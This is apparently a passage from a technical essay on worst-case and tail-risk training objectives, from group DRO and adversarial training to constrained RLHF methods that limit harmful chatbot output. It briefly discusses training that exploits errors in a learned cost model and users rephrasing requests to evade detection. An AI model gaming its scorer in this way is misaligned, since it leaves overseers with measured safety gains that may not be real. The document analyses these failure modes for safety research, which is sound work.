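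At first, with standard settings, group DRO helped little on CelebA and MultiNLI. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% under both methods, although average accuracy was nearly 95%. On MultiNLI, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 65.7% to 66.4%. The gain was larger on Waterbirds, from 60.0% to 76.9%, but worst-group accuracy was still 20 points below the average.

### When the worst-case objective has nothing to do

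This happened because both methods fitted the training data almost perfectly, with at least 99% accuracy in every group. If the loss is close to zero on every training example, the highest group loss is also close to zero, and changing the groups' weights barely changes the weighted loss. The worst-case objective is then already satisfied and has no further effect on the model.

A model can fit 1,387 blond men perfectly without learning to recognise blond men. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can happen in a small artificial problem. The classifier used a misleading feature for the common cases and memorised the rare ones from random noise in their other features. Memorising that noise did not help it classify new members of the rare groups, because their noise was different.

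Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the models from fitting perfectly. In one version they raised the usual penalty on large coefficients by a factor of 1,000 or 10,000, and in another they stopped training early. Some training errors then remain, and the objective determines which groups they fall on. These are the test accuracies with early stopping, in per cent:

| Dataset | Average, average-loss training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, average-loss training | Worst group, group DRO |
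|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

On CelebA, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 63 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points compared with average-loss training. This comparison somewhat overstates group DRO's advantage, because early stopping reduced the worst-group accuracy of average-loss training from 41.1% to 25.0%. When Sagawa and colleagues picked the best settings for each method separately, the gap was still very large, with average-loss training reaching 47.8% and group DRO 88.9%.

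### A larger margin for smaller groups

Stopping early or penalising large coefficients narrows the gap between training and test performance, but not equally for all groups. With the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training. For the largest group the drop was 1.0 point. The training loss is thus a much too hopeful estimate for small groups, and Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a margin to each group's loss before taking the maximum:

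$$\min_h \max_g \left\{ \hat R_g(h) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

Here $\hat R_g(h)$ is the average training loss in group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group, and $C$ is a constant that the developers choose. With $C = 2$, the margin is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498 examples. Suppose the training loss is 0.20 for the waterbirds on land and 0.30 for the largest group. Plain group DRO would focus on the largest group, which has the higher loss. Adding the margins gives 0.47 and 0.33, so training instead focuses on the small group until its loss is about 0.23 below the other's.

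The adjustment would do nothing in average-loss training, where it adds the same constant to every model's score.

It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the drops were more similar across groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8% and average accuracy barely changed. More caution was not always better. At $C = 4$, the small Waterbirds groups improved at the expense of the large ones, and the best value in validation was $C = 2$.

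This is an additive safety margin that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, like the allowance in an upper confidence bound. But that allowance follows from a chosen failure probability, whereas $C$ is tuned on held-out data and comes with no guarantee.

### Is it enough to rebalance the data?

The obvious remedy for rare groups is to make them a larger share of the training data. Developers can show the model examples from small groups more often (reweighting) or discard examples from large groups until all groups are the same size (subsampling).

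Sagawa and colleagues found that reweighting with equal weight on every group came within a few points of group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, which was worse than average-loss training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal weights can put too much emphasis on a group that is rare but easy. When the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights leads to the same model as group DRO, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. In a constructed example with two cases, the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but training with any fixed weights results in 1.0.

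Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison with more careful tuning. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method and ran each combination five times. They also added CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which the task is to spot toxic ones. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Dataset | Average-loss training | Reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
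| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| Mean | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

Group DRO had the best mean only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Subsampling also took about a seventh of the training time. On Waterbirds, it kept 224 of the 4,795 photographs and did at least as well as methods that used them all.

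I find the first column at least as striking. Average-loss training reached 79.7% on CelebA, while the best result in the 2019 experiment was 47.8%. The set-ups differ in several ways, but a wider search over ordinary settings seems to have closed most of the gap without any change to the objective.

 

That search chose settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels on the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, with a drop of 15 points for Group DRO. Every method in the table therefore depends on group labels in the validation set, including the methods that ignore groups during training.

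Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, trained text classifiers on data from two sources, with positive cases four times as common in one source as in the other, and then reversed the pattern in testing. Over three datasets, on drug abuse, hospital deaths and hate speech, worst-group accuracy averaged 57% for both average-loss training and group DRO. Repeating examples from small groups gave 64%, and discarding examples from large groups gave 65%, the best of 18 methods. The smaller groups each held about a tenth of the training data, so the experiment did not test very rare groups.

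Group DRO did better in other comparisons, though rarely best:

- On five benchmarks of tabular data, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports an average worst-group accuracy of 71.8% for group DRO and 73.7% for a newer robust method with the same group labels.
- In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), it generally corrected models more than retraining their last layer did, but less than two newer methods. On one artificial dataset it raised accuracy on the minority groups from almost nothing to about half, and lowered it on the majority groups.
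- For a language model with 70 billion parameters, *STaR-DRO* (2026) found lower group losses with group DRO than with ordinary fine-tuning. A modified version cut them by a further 34% on average.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes all its group DRO figures from earlier papers. The CelebA results show how much such figures depend on tuning, so comparisons like this one call for caution. The choice of groups also matters, and *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) reports that very fine groups break up the training signal and prevent effective robust learning.

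On this evidence, group DRO usually beats untuned average-loss training, but on most datasets it does little or no better than simple rebalancing. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, which seems sensible for anyone who has the group labels.

### A limit on the ratio of group risks

Group DRO makes the worst group's loss as low as it can, without saying how much worse than the others a group may fare. The fairness safety factor of Varshney and Alemzadeh sets that limit. If $R_p$ is the average loss in a protected group and $R_u$ the average loss among everyone else, the model must satisfy

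$$\frac{R_p(h)}{R_u(h)} \le \frac54.$$

(Their printed formula adds up the loss in each group without dividing by the group's share of the population. Taken literally, it would let a group that makes up a tenth of the population have an average loss 11 times as high as other people's.)

The early-stopped CelebA models show how hard the 5/4 limit is to meet. Under average-loss training, the worst group's error rate was 75.0% and the overall rate was 5.4%, a ratio of about 14. Under group DRO, the rates were 11.7% and 8.2%, a ratio of about 1.4, which is still above the limit. Part of the fall in the ratio came from a higher error rate outside the worst group.

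A classifier can meet the four-fifths rule and still exceed this limit, which is based on that rule. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes the rule as the dominant American legal test for adverse impact, under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Suppose a lender approves 80% of one group and 64% of another. The ratio is exactly four-fifths, so the lender passes. But the refusal rates are 20% and 36%, a ratio of 1.8, so the lender is far over the 5/4 limit if the harm is being refused a loan.

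A model can also meet a limit on the ratio by performing worse on the better-off group. Suppose 5% of patients have a condition that hides the disease, so every model errs on at least 10% of them, while an error rate of 1% is possible for the rest. To satisfy the limit, the model must err on at least 8% of the other patients. This raises the overall error rate from 1.45% to 8.1% without benefiting anyone. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves a general bound of this kind for any non-negative loss. When one group has errors that no model can avoid, near-equality forces the overall loss up towards that group's minimum.

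Than also shows that strict ratios can require exponentially more data even when a perfect and fair model exists. Than sets a minimum for the denominator to keep the ratio stable when both risks are tiny, so relative differences between risks below that minimum are ignored. Combining the ratio with a limit on each group's own risk would also reduce levelling down, at least enough to rule out the 8%.

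### New domains

Rare groups are at least present in the training data, but a model also has to work on data from sources that nobody has sampled. Researchers call each source a domain. For example, a model that identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras will eventually be used on photographs from a camera in a new place, with a different background and light.

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat domains as random draws from a larger population of domains. A model then has a whole distribution of risks, one for each domain, and they minimise a high quantile of it:

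$$\min_{h,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_e\bigl(R_e(h) \le t\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Here $R_e(h)$ is the risk in domain $e$, and $\alpha$ is the share of domains allowed to exceed $t$. A higher confidence level $1-\alpha$ is more cautious. (Eastwood and colleagues use α for the confidence level itself.) A level of 50% protects the typical domain, and 100% gives the worst-case problem.

A few training domains provide only a few risks from which to estimate the quantile, so Eastwood and colleagues fit a smooth curve to them that extends past the highest one. This allows for new domains that are worse than any seen so far. If the curve is a normal distribution, the estimated quantile is the mean risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation, 1.28 at 90% confidence and 2.33 at 99%. Suppose one model's risks have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and another's have a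 mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The first model has the lower estimated quantile at 50% confidence (0.20 against 0.30), but the second has the lower one at 90% (0.31 against 0.33). As the confidence level approaches 100%, the standard deviation outweighs the mean, and training favours models whose risk is the same in every domain. For linear models, under some conditions, the method then finds the predictor that uses only the causes of the outcome.

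A test with coloured digits shows that training for the worst training domain can fail in a new domain. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. Shape gave the right answer 75% of the time in every domain. Colour gave it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. Group DRO minimises the worst loss over mixtures of the two training domains, and colour is more reliable than shape in all of them. Its test accuracy was 29.0%, compared with 27.9% for average-loss training. Quantile risk minimisation reached 71.4%, close to the 72.1% of a model trained on grey digits, but only 53.4% without an initial period of ordinary training.

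The camera data provide a more realistic test, with 243 cameras for training, 48 for testing and 182 species. These are the losses on the new cameras:

| Training method | Mean | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile risk, 90% confidence | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile risk, 99% confidence | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

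Group DRO did worse than average-loss training even on the worst new camera, presumably because the worst cameras in training did not help much in predicting the worst ones in testing. The quantile method had the best tail and also the lowest mean, although its objective does not guarantee the latter. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few to represent the population.

On a dataset of molecules with 44,930 training domains, the method at 99% confidence raised the mean loss slightly, from 0.051 to 0.053, and lowered the worst domain's loss from 16.04 to 7.16. Each test domain held fewer than four molecules on average, so the worst loss reflects only a few cases. On five standard image collections with four or six domains each, the method's average accuracy was 64.1%, against 63.3% for average-loss training and 60.9% for group DRO. These collections have too few domains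 for a meaningful comparison of tails.

Eastwood and colleagues argue against worst-case training for two reasons. The training data cover only some domains, so preparing for every possible one is impossible without assumptions about how domains differ. The worst possible domain is also unlikely to occur, so a model built for it gives up performance for little benefit. They add that a confidence level is easier to interpret than the tuning constants of rival methods.

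The second argument depends on how the model performs in the domains beyond the quantile, such as the 10% of hospitals in which a diagnostic model may fail badly. Interpreting the confidence level also requires the domains to be independent random draws, which Eastwood and colleagues admit is rarely true. Hospitals, for example, share suppliers and funders. Eastwood and colleagues propose collecting data from, say, 100 randomly chosen American hospitals before deploying a system in all of them. That would make the 90% meaningful, though data from 100 hospitals would still provide little information about a 99.9% quantile.

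### Altered inputs

Change every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, in a direction chosen to mislead, and an ordinary classifier will usually give a wrong answer. Adversarial training prepares for this by replacing each example's loss with the highest loss that any permitted alteration could cause:

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\bigl(h(x+\delta), y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

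The set $\Delta$ contains the permitted alterations $\delta$. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, each colour value may usually change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and this limit is the safety margin. The objective is again a worst-case loss, but the uncertainty set is drawn around each input instead of around the whole distribution. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program makes several small changes to the image that each raise the loss, then trains on the altered image. Repeating this throughout training makes the method slow.

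It also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, explain why with a simple model. Two classes of points form round clouds on opposite sides of the origin, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. An attacker who can move any point a distance $\epsilon$ towards the other class in effect shifts each cloud towards the other by $\epsilon$. The more the clouds overlap, the more a classifier gains by guessing the more common class, so the best boundary moves further into the rarer one.

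Suppose each cloud's centre is 2 units from the origin, the rarer class makes up 10% of cases, and $\epsilon = 1$. The boundary with the lowest error on unaltered points misclassifies 1.2% of them, but 8.7% when an attacker moves them. Switching to the boundary with the lowest error under attack reduces the error on altered points to 7.0% but raises the error on unaltered points to 1.9%.

The same formulas show that the trade-off disappears when the two classes are equally common. The best boundary then runs midway between the clouds with or without an attacker, so robustness does not reduce accuracy on unaltered points. An attacker still causes more errors, but no other boundary would do better. Experiments also suggest that the loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs depends on the task. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Robey and colleagues measured 99.4% accuracy on clean images after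 ordinary training and 99.2% after a standard form of adversarial training, which raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to 94%.

CIFAR-10 is harder. These are their results from 2022, in per cent:

| Training method | Clean images | Under attack | Right on at least 99% of random alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 94.4 | 1.3 | 79.2 |
| Adversarial training, standard form (PGD) | 84.4 | 47.1 | 82.3 |
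| Adversarial training, best under attack (DALE) | 84.8 | 50.0 | 82.9 |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.8 | 0.7 | 88.6 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points and still left half the images misclassified under attack. The later and much larger *PRBench* comparison (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained 229 models on seven datasets and also found that adversarial training improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

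### Most alterations instead of all

The last row of the table shows a compromise that Robey and colleagues propose. They ignore the worst share $\rho$ of alterations to each image and minimise the highest loss among the rest, which is a quantile of the loss over random alterations. Because quantiles are awkward to train on, their algorithm minimises the CVaR over alterations instead. It samples alterations at random rather than searching for the worst one, so it takes much less computation than adversarial training.

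In the two-cloud model, ignoring even a tiny share of alterations removes almost all of the accuracy loss when the data have many dimensions. Only the part of an alteration that points towards the other class does any harm, and in many dimensions a random alteration is nearly perpendicular to that direction. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has 3,072 colour values. Of random alterations of length up to $\epsilon$ in that many dimensions, 99% move a point less than about $0.04\,\epsilon$ towards the other class. A classifier that may ignore the remaining 1% therefore only has to withstand shifts about 25 times smaller than the worst case of $\epsilon$.

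The experiment supports this. The compromise lost only 0.6 points of clean accuracy and did best on random alterations, but its accuracy under attack was 0.7%, lower than with ordinary training, because an attacker looks for the rare alterations that the method ignores. The method therefore provides a reasonable margin against sensor noise or image compression, but none against a person who chooses the alteration. The argument from high dimensions also does not reduce the accuracy lost through full worst-case training.

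Adversarial training may be the better choice even for random alterations. In most cases in *PRBench*, it improved robustness to them more than the methods designed for that purpose, though those methods kept higher clean accuracy. This seems to contradict the table, but part of the difference may come from how robustness is measured. Adversarial training classified fewer clean images correctly, but a larger share of those images stayed correct under 99% of random alterations, about 98% for the best adversarial training compared with 94% for the compromise.

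*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) combines the two approaches. It generates harmful alterations as adversarial training does, but weights each one in proportion to $e^{-c \times \text{loss}}$, so those with the highest loss count least. With $c = 1$, an alteration with a loss of 1 gets about seven times the weight of one with a loss of 3. CVaR, by contrast, puts all its weight on the highest losses. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir report consistent gains in robustness to random alterations, which fits the idea that a model can use too much of its capacity on a few extreme cases.

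## Experiments on language models: limits on harmful output

Unlike a classifier, which usually gives the same answer each time it is given the same image, a chatbot generates its words partly at random, so it may answer a prompt harmlessly a thousand times and harmfully once. Its developers therefore have to decide which measure of harm across its possible answers to limit. Early experiments limited the average harmfulness, and later ones added an allowance for sampling error or focused on the worst answers.

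### What a limit on the average allows

Dai and colleagues originally wanted the cost to be at most zero for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a condition on each possible answer, so Safe RLHF limits the average instead:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c] + d \le 0.$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, and $r$ and $c$ are the reward and cost of its answers. The constant $d$ is an additive safety margin. With $d = 2$, the average cost must be −2 or lower, so the limit τ is −2.

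During training, each answer's score is its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. The training program raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and the middle values of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable weight.

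Researchers trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds and, from the second round on, added prompts they had devised to draw out harmful answers. Human raters judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Their ratings of helpfulness also rose, by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to the final model winning about 89% of comparisons with the original.

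A limit on the average harm score can still permit a severely harmful answer. Nineteen answers with a score of −1 and one with a score of 19 average exactly zero. If the scores of the harmless answers fall to −2, the average drops to −0.95, although the harmful answer is as bad as before. Training can therefore satisfy the limit by improving answers that were already acceptable.

The scale of the cost adds to the problem, because it reflects how reliably people agree that an answer is harmful, not how much damage the answer would do. In the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 5 between two costs means that people would pick the higher-cost answer as more harmful 99.3% of the time, and a difference of 10 raises this to 99.995%. A crude insult might therefore have a higher cost than plausible but dangerous medical advice.

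### An allowance for sampling error

Even the average cost is only an estimate. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a Seldonian safety test on held-out prompts. Their method, HC-RLHF, also makes the limit stricter during training, so that the model is likely to pass:

$$\text{mean cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation} \;\le\; \tau.$$

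The multiplier $K$ has two parts:

$$K = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}}{\sqrt n}.$$

$B$ is the size of a training batch, $n$ is the number of cases in the final test, and $t$ is a quantile of Student's distribution, about 1.3 when δ = 0.1. The first part allows for noise in the batch, and the second allows for the final test. The coefficients 4 and 2 enlarge the allowance because training in effect tests many versions of the model. Chittepu and colleagues chose these values because they gave a good balance of safety and helpfulness.

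In the experiments, δ was 0.1 and the final test had 4,000 cases. If $B$ is 128 (32 answers on each of four processors), $K$ is about 0.50. If the costs have a standard deviation of 10 and the limit is zero, training aims for an average cost of about −5, but the final test accepts any average below about −0.2. Nearly all of the training margin therefore comes from tuned coefficients, and the guarantee comes only from the final test.

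The constraint still limits only the average cost. If costs followed a bell curve, a model that only just met the training constraint with $K = 0.50$ would have about 31% of its answers above the limit. Like other statistical margins, this one depends on future prompts resembling the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

They tested the method on three open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. To check the guarantee, they trained the smallest model 30 times, each time on a sample of 1,000 prompts and with a limit of zero. All 30 trained models passed the safety test and met the limit on a large held-out dataset.

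The exact bound for counted errors puts the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence after 30 successes in 30 independent trials, which is only just under the promised 10%. The evidence here is somewhat weaker because the 30 samples came from resampling the same data. Every model passed, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject a bad one.

A second experiment varied the limit for LLaMA3.2-3B, with one trial of each method:

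| Limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | exceeded | exceeded |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

This is roughly what one would expect, since a method that aims exactly at the limit will often land slightly above it once the limit is strict enough to matter. A method that aims lower has room for error. Safe RLHF could also aim lower by using a larger $d$. The advantages of HC-RLHF are that it adjusts its margin to the spread of the costs and runs a test that can reject the result.

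### Why helpfulness did not fall

Measured helpfulness rose despite the extra caution. On 100 new prompts, a language model judged the HC-RLHF version of LLaMA3.2-3B more helpful in 55 cases and the Safe RLHF version more helpful in 30, with 15 ties. For harmlessness the split was 46 to 29, with 25 ties. The judge was GPT-4 according to the main text, but the smaller GPT-4o mini according to the appendix. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as the first would occur by chance about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the second about 6%. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar.

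The stricter constraint cannot itself explain the gain. Every model that satisfies it also satisfies the looser one, so tightening the constraint cannot raise the highest attainable reward. The gain must come from how well each training run worked, from chance, or from differences in how the judge and the reward model score helpfulness.

The optimiser is one possible explanation. HC-RLHF used a simple method that compares two answers to each prompt, whereas Safe RLHF was developed with PPO, a more complicated algorithm that is sensitive to its settings. The limit, even with its margin, may also have had little effect because training would have met it anyway. With τ = 0, the cost model rated 97% to 99% of the HC-RLHF answers safe, which suggests an average cost well below zero.

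The choice of prompts also matters, because the training data came from a collection built around harmful requests, where a clear refusal with an explanation can seem both safer and more helpful than a clumsy answer. Excessive caution would reduce helpfulness most on innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and the comparison did not measure these separately. The experiment therefore shows that a margin on average cost need not reduce helpfulness on prompts from this kind of collection, but it does not show whether the margin reduces helpfulness on other prompts.

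### Comparing whole distributions of cost

A model could also be required to improve on a reference model across the whole range of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, base such a method on first-order stochastic dominance. Dominance would mean that every quantile of the new model's cost is at or below the reference model's. Their method, RAD, replaces this strict condition with a total:

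$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\bigl(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\bigr)_+ \,dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of answers do not exceed, $w(q)$ is the weight on that quantile, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. During training, an answer receives a bonus for each quantile that its cost falls below, and the size of the bonus depends on that quantile's weight.

The weights work as in a spectral risk measure, so equal weights give the mean and CVaR weights focus on the tail. Linear weights, $w(q) = 2q$, rise gradually and put 36% of the total weight on the worst fifth. RAD also works with power and exponential weights, which can be made steeper, with the Wang distortion, a formula from insurance, and with a narrow peak at a single quantile.

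The total includes improvements but not deteriorations, so a model can satisfy the constraint without dominating the reference, as Chittepu and colleagues state. Suppose the new model's cost is 20 lower for the best nine-tenths of quantiles and 50 higher for the worst tenth. With equal weights, the total is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, above a required 10, even though the worst answers have become much worse. The weighted risk is guaranteed to fall by $\kappa$ only if no quantile with positive weight gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues report that such deteriorations typically approach zero by the end of training.

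The exact formula also doesn't reward a small improvement at a quantile where the new model is still worse than the reference. The smoothed version used in training may reduce this problem, since it spreads the comparison over neighbouring quantiles.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with each set of weights, using three random seeds. The first results below are for test prompts from BeaverTails, the dataset that supplied the training preferences. The others are for HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts not used in training. On HarmBench, GPT-4o mini compared each model's answers with Safe RLHF's, and the remaining cases were ties.

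| Weights | Rated safe on BeaverTails | Less harmful on HarmBench | More harmful on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Single quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

On BeaverTails, the cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 55% of the starting model's. Most versions of RAD did better than Safe RLHF, but those with equal weights and a single quantile did not. Similar results are unsurprising with equal weights, since RAD then controls much the same thing as Safe RLHF.

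CVaR weights gave the highest share of safe answers and clearly reduced the tail risk, but they lowered the average cost, relative to the starting model, about 92% as much as Safe RLHF did. The single-quantile version lowered it only about 53% as much. The reward model rated the answers of these two versions, and of the linear one, less helpful than Safe RLHF's. The other four versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF, so power, exponential or Wang weights seem a better compromise for a general-purpose chatbot.

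The HarmBench differences are less certain. The power and exponential versions had the clearest advantage, at 8 to 10 percentage points, but the shares for several other versions varied by 7 points or more between seeds. CVaR weights did best on the familiar prompts but were only slightly ahead of Safe RLHF on the new ones.

### Training on the worst answers

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) had earlier used CVaR to train language models, without a separate limit on cost. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, they objected that a constraint on the average lets good answers offset bad ones. They used one reward model and trained on the answers with the lowest rewards.

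Training only on failures from the start would deprive the model of successful examples. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore began with a model already tuned on acceptable text, trained it on all its answers for a while, and then gradually narrowed each batch to the worst ones. They used this method to train GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early language models, to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. In their results for GPT-2, the method beat ordinary training over the whole range of prompts, with the largest gains on the most negative or toxic ones.

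This approach fixes the tail fraction α before training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train one model that takes α as an input each time someone uses it. A small network turns α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's parameters. Another small network estimates the quantile that separates the tail from the rest, which is $\eta$ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, the adjustable parts add about 1% to the model's size.

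Liu and colleagues trained with α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested values in between. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt and averaged the scores of the worst 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. They did not report plain averages for these tests, so the worst 80% is the closest substitute. Higher scores are better in these results for Pythia-70M:

| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
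|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the film reviews, a small α protected the worst answers but lowered the broader average. Training at α = 0.9 left the worst fifth with a lower score than before training, although these scores varied a good deal between runs. On the harmlessness task, training at α = 0.1 gave better results for both the worst 20% and the worst 80%, so there was no such trade-off. However, that task rewarded only low cost, so a model that refused everything might also have scored well.

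The adjustable model performed nearly as well as models trained separately for each α. Raising α from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered the harmlessness score for the worst fifth of answers from 8.55 to 6.12. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* does not settle which α to choose. Liu and colleagues know of no generally accepted way to choose it in any field that uses CVaR, and report that people usually rely on regulations or try several values. For medical, legal and emergency uses, they recommend restricting users to a tested range of α and logging their choices, since someone could raise α to make the model less careful.

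The objective can also miss harm concentrated in a few prompts, because it takes the worst answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts. If a model always answers one prompt in a hundred harmfully, good answers to the other 99 can hide the problem, however small α is. A developer who worries more about rare prompts than about occasional bad answers would need to take the tail over prompts as well.

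*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also moves the trade-off between reward and cost from training to use. It leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts how the system generates answers.

### Answers too rare to sample

As with CVaR on any dataset, training can correct only the bad answers that appear in its samples, and these become rarer as the model improves. A product that handles billions of requests could still produce many bad answers.

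Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find them. This helper learns to sample answers roughly in proportion to

$$p(y)\,e^{-\beta r(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ is the main model's probability of giving answer $y$ and $r(y)$ is its reward. With $\beta = 1$, an answer with a reward of −5 gets about 22,000 times as much extra weight as one with a reward of 5. The factor $p(y)$ keeps the search on answers that the main model might actually give. Training then lowers the main model's probability of the answers found, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues to raise its average reward.

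In a small test, a model completed the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which are words or parts of words. Zhao and colleagues could therefore calculate the exact probability that a completion contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little progress. The new method, RePULSe, continued to reduce it, reaching a much lower level with almost the same average reward.

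The larger experiments used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, and counted an answer as bad if its reward fell below −5 or −7 respectively. Lower probabilities of bad answers generally came with a lower average return, which is the reward minus a penalty for diverging from the original model. RePULSe offered a better trade-off than the alternatives, though for the smaller model only when the probability of bad answers was low. It did so with half as many updates to the main model, because sampling from the helper used the rest of the computing budget.

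That advantage depends on training for long enough. When Zhao and colleagues weakened the penalty for straying, training took longer to settle, and ordinary methods given twice as many passes through the data did much better than RePULSe. They also warn that the helper is in effect trained to be harmful, so a capable one could do damage if it leaked.

The tests were too small to measure the rarest failures. Each version of the smaller model gave 50,000 test answers. Even if none had been bad, the true rate of bad answers could still have been about 60 in a million, far above the one-in-a-million rate of the failures that motivate the work. The helper may reduce such failures, but ordinary sampling on this scale could not confirm it.

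### Errors in the scorer

Most of these results depend on learned scores. In the experiments with HC-RLHF and RAD, the cost model that guided training also measured much of the improvement. If training exploited an error in that model, the result would look like an improvement.

More test data does not correct errors in the cost model. Suppose costs have a standard deviation of 10, the limit on average cost is zero, and the cost model scores a trained model's answers 1 point too low on average. With 4,000 test answers and δ = 0.1, the allowance for sampling error is about 0.2. A model with a measured average of −0.2 just passes, although its true average is 0.8. With 400,000 answers, the allowance shrinks to 0.02, but the 1-point error remains. The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, and extra data only make the estimate of that average more precise.

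A cost threshold of zero has a clear meaning only if the training data determine where zero lies. In Safe RLHF, the cost model learns from labels that mark each answer as harmful or harmless, which place zero at the boundary between them. HC-RLHF drops those labels and learns only from comparisons between answers, which cannot determine where zero lies because adding the same number to every cost leaves them unchanged. A test against τ = 0 may therefore certify an arbitrary level of harm. RAD's constraint avoids this problem because it compares two models, so the added number cancels, but its reported shares of safe answers still depend on a threshold.

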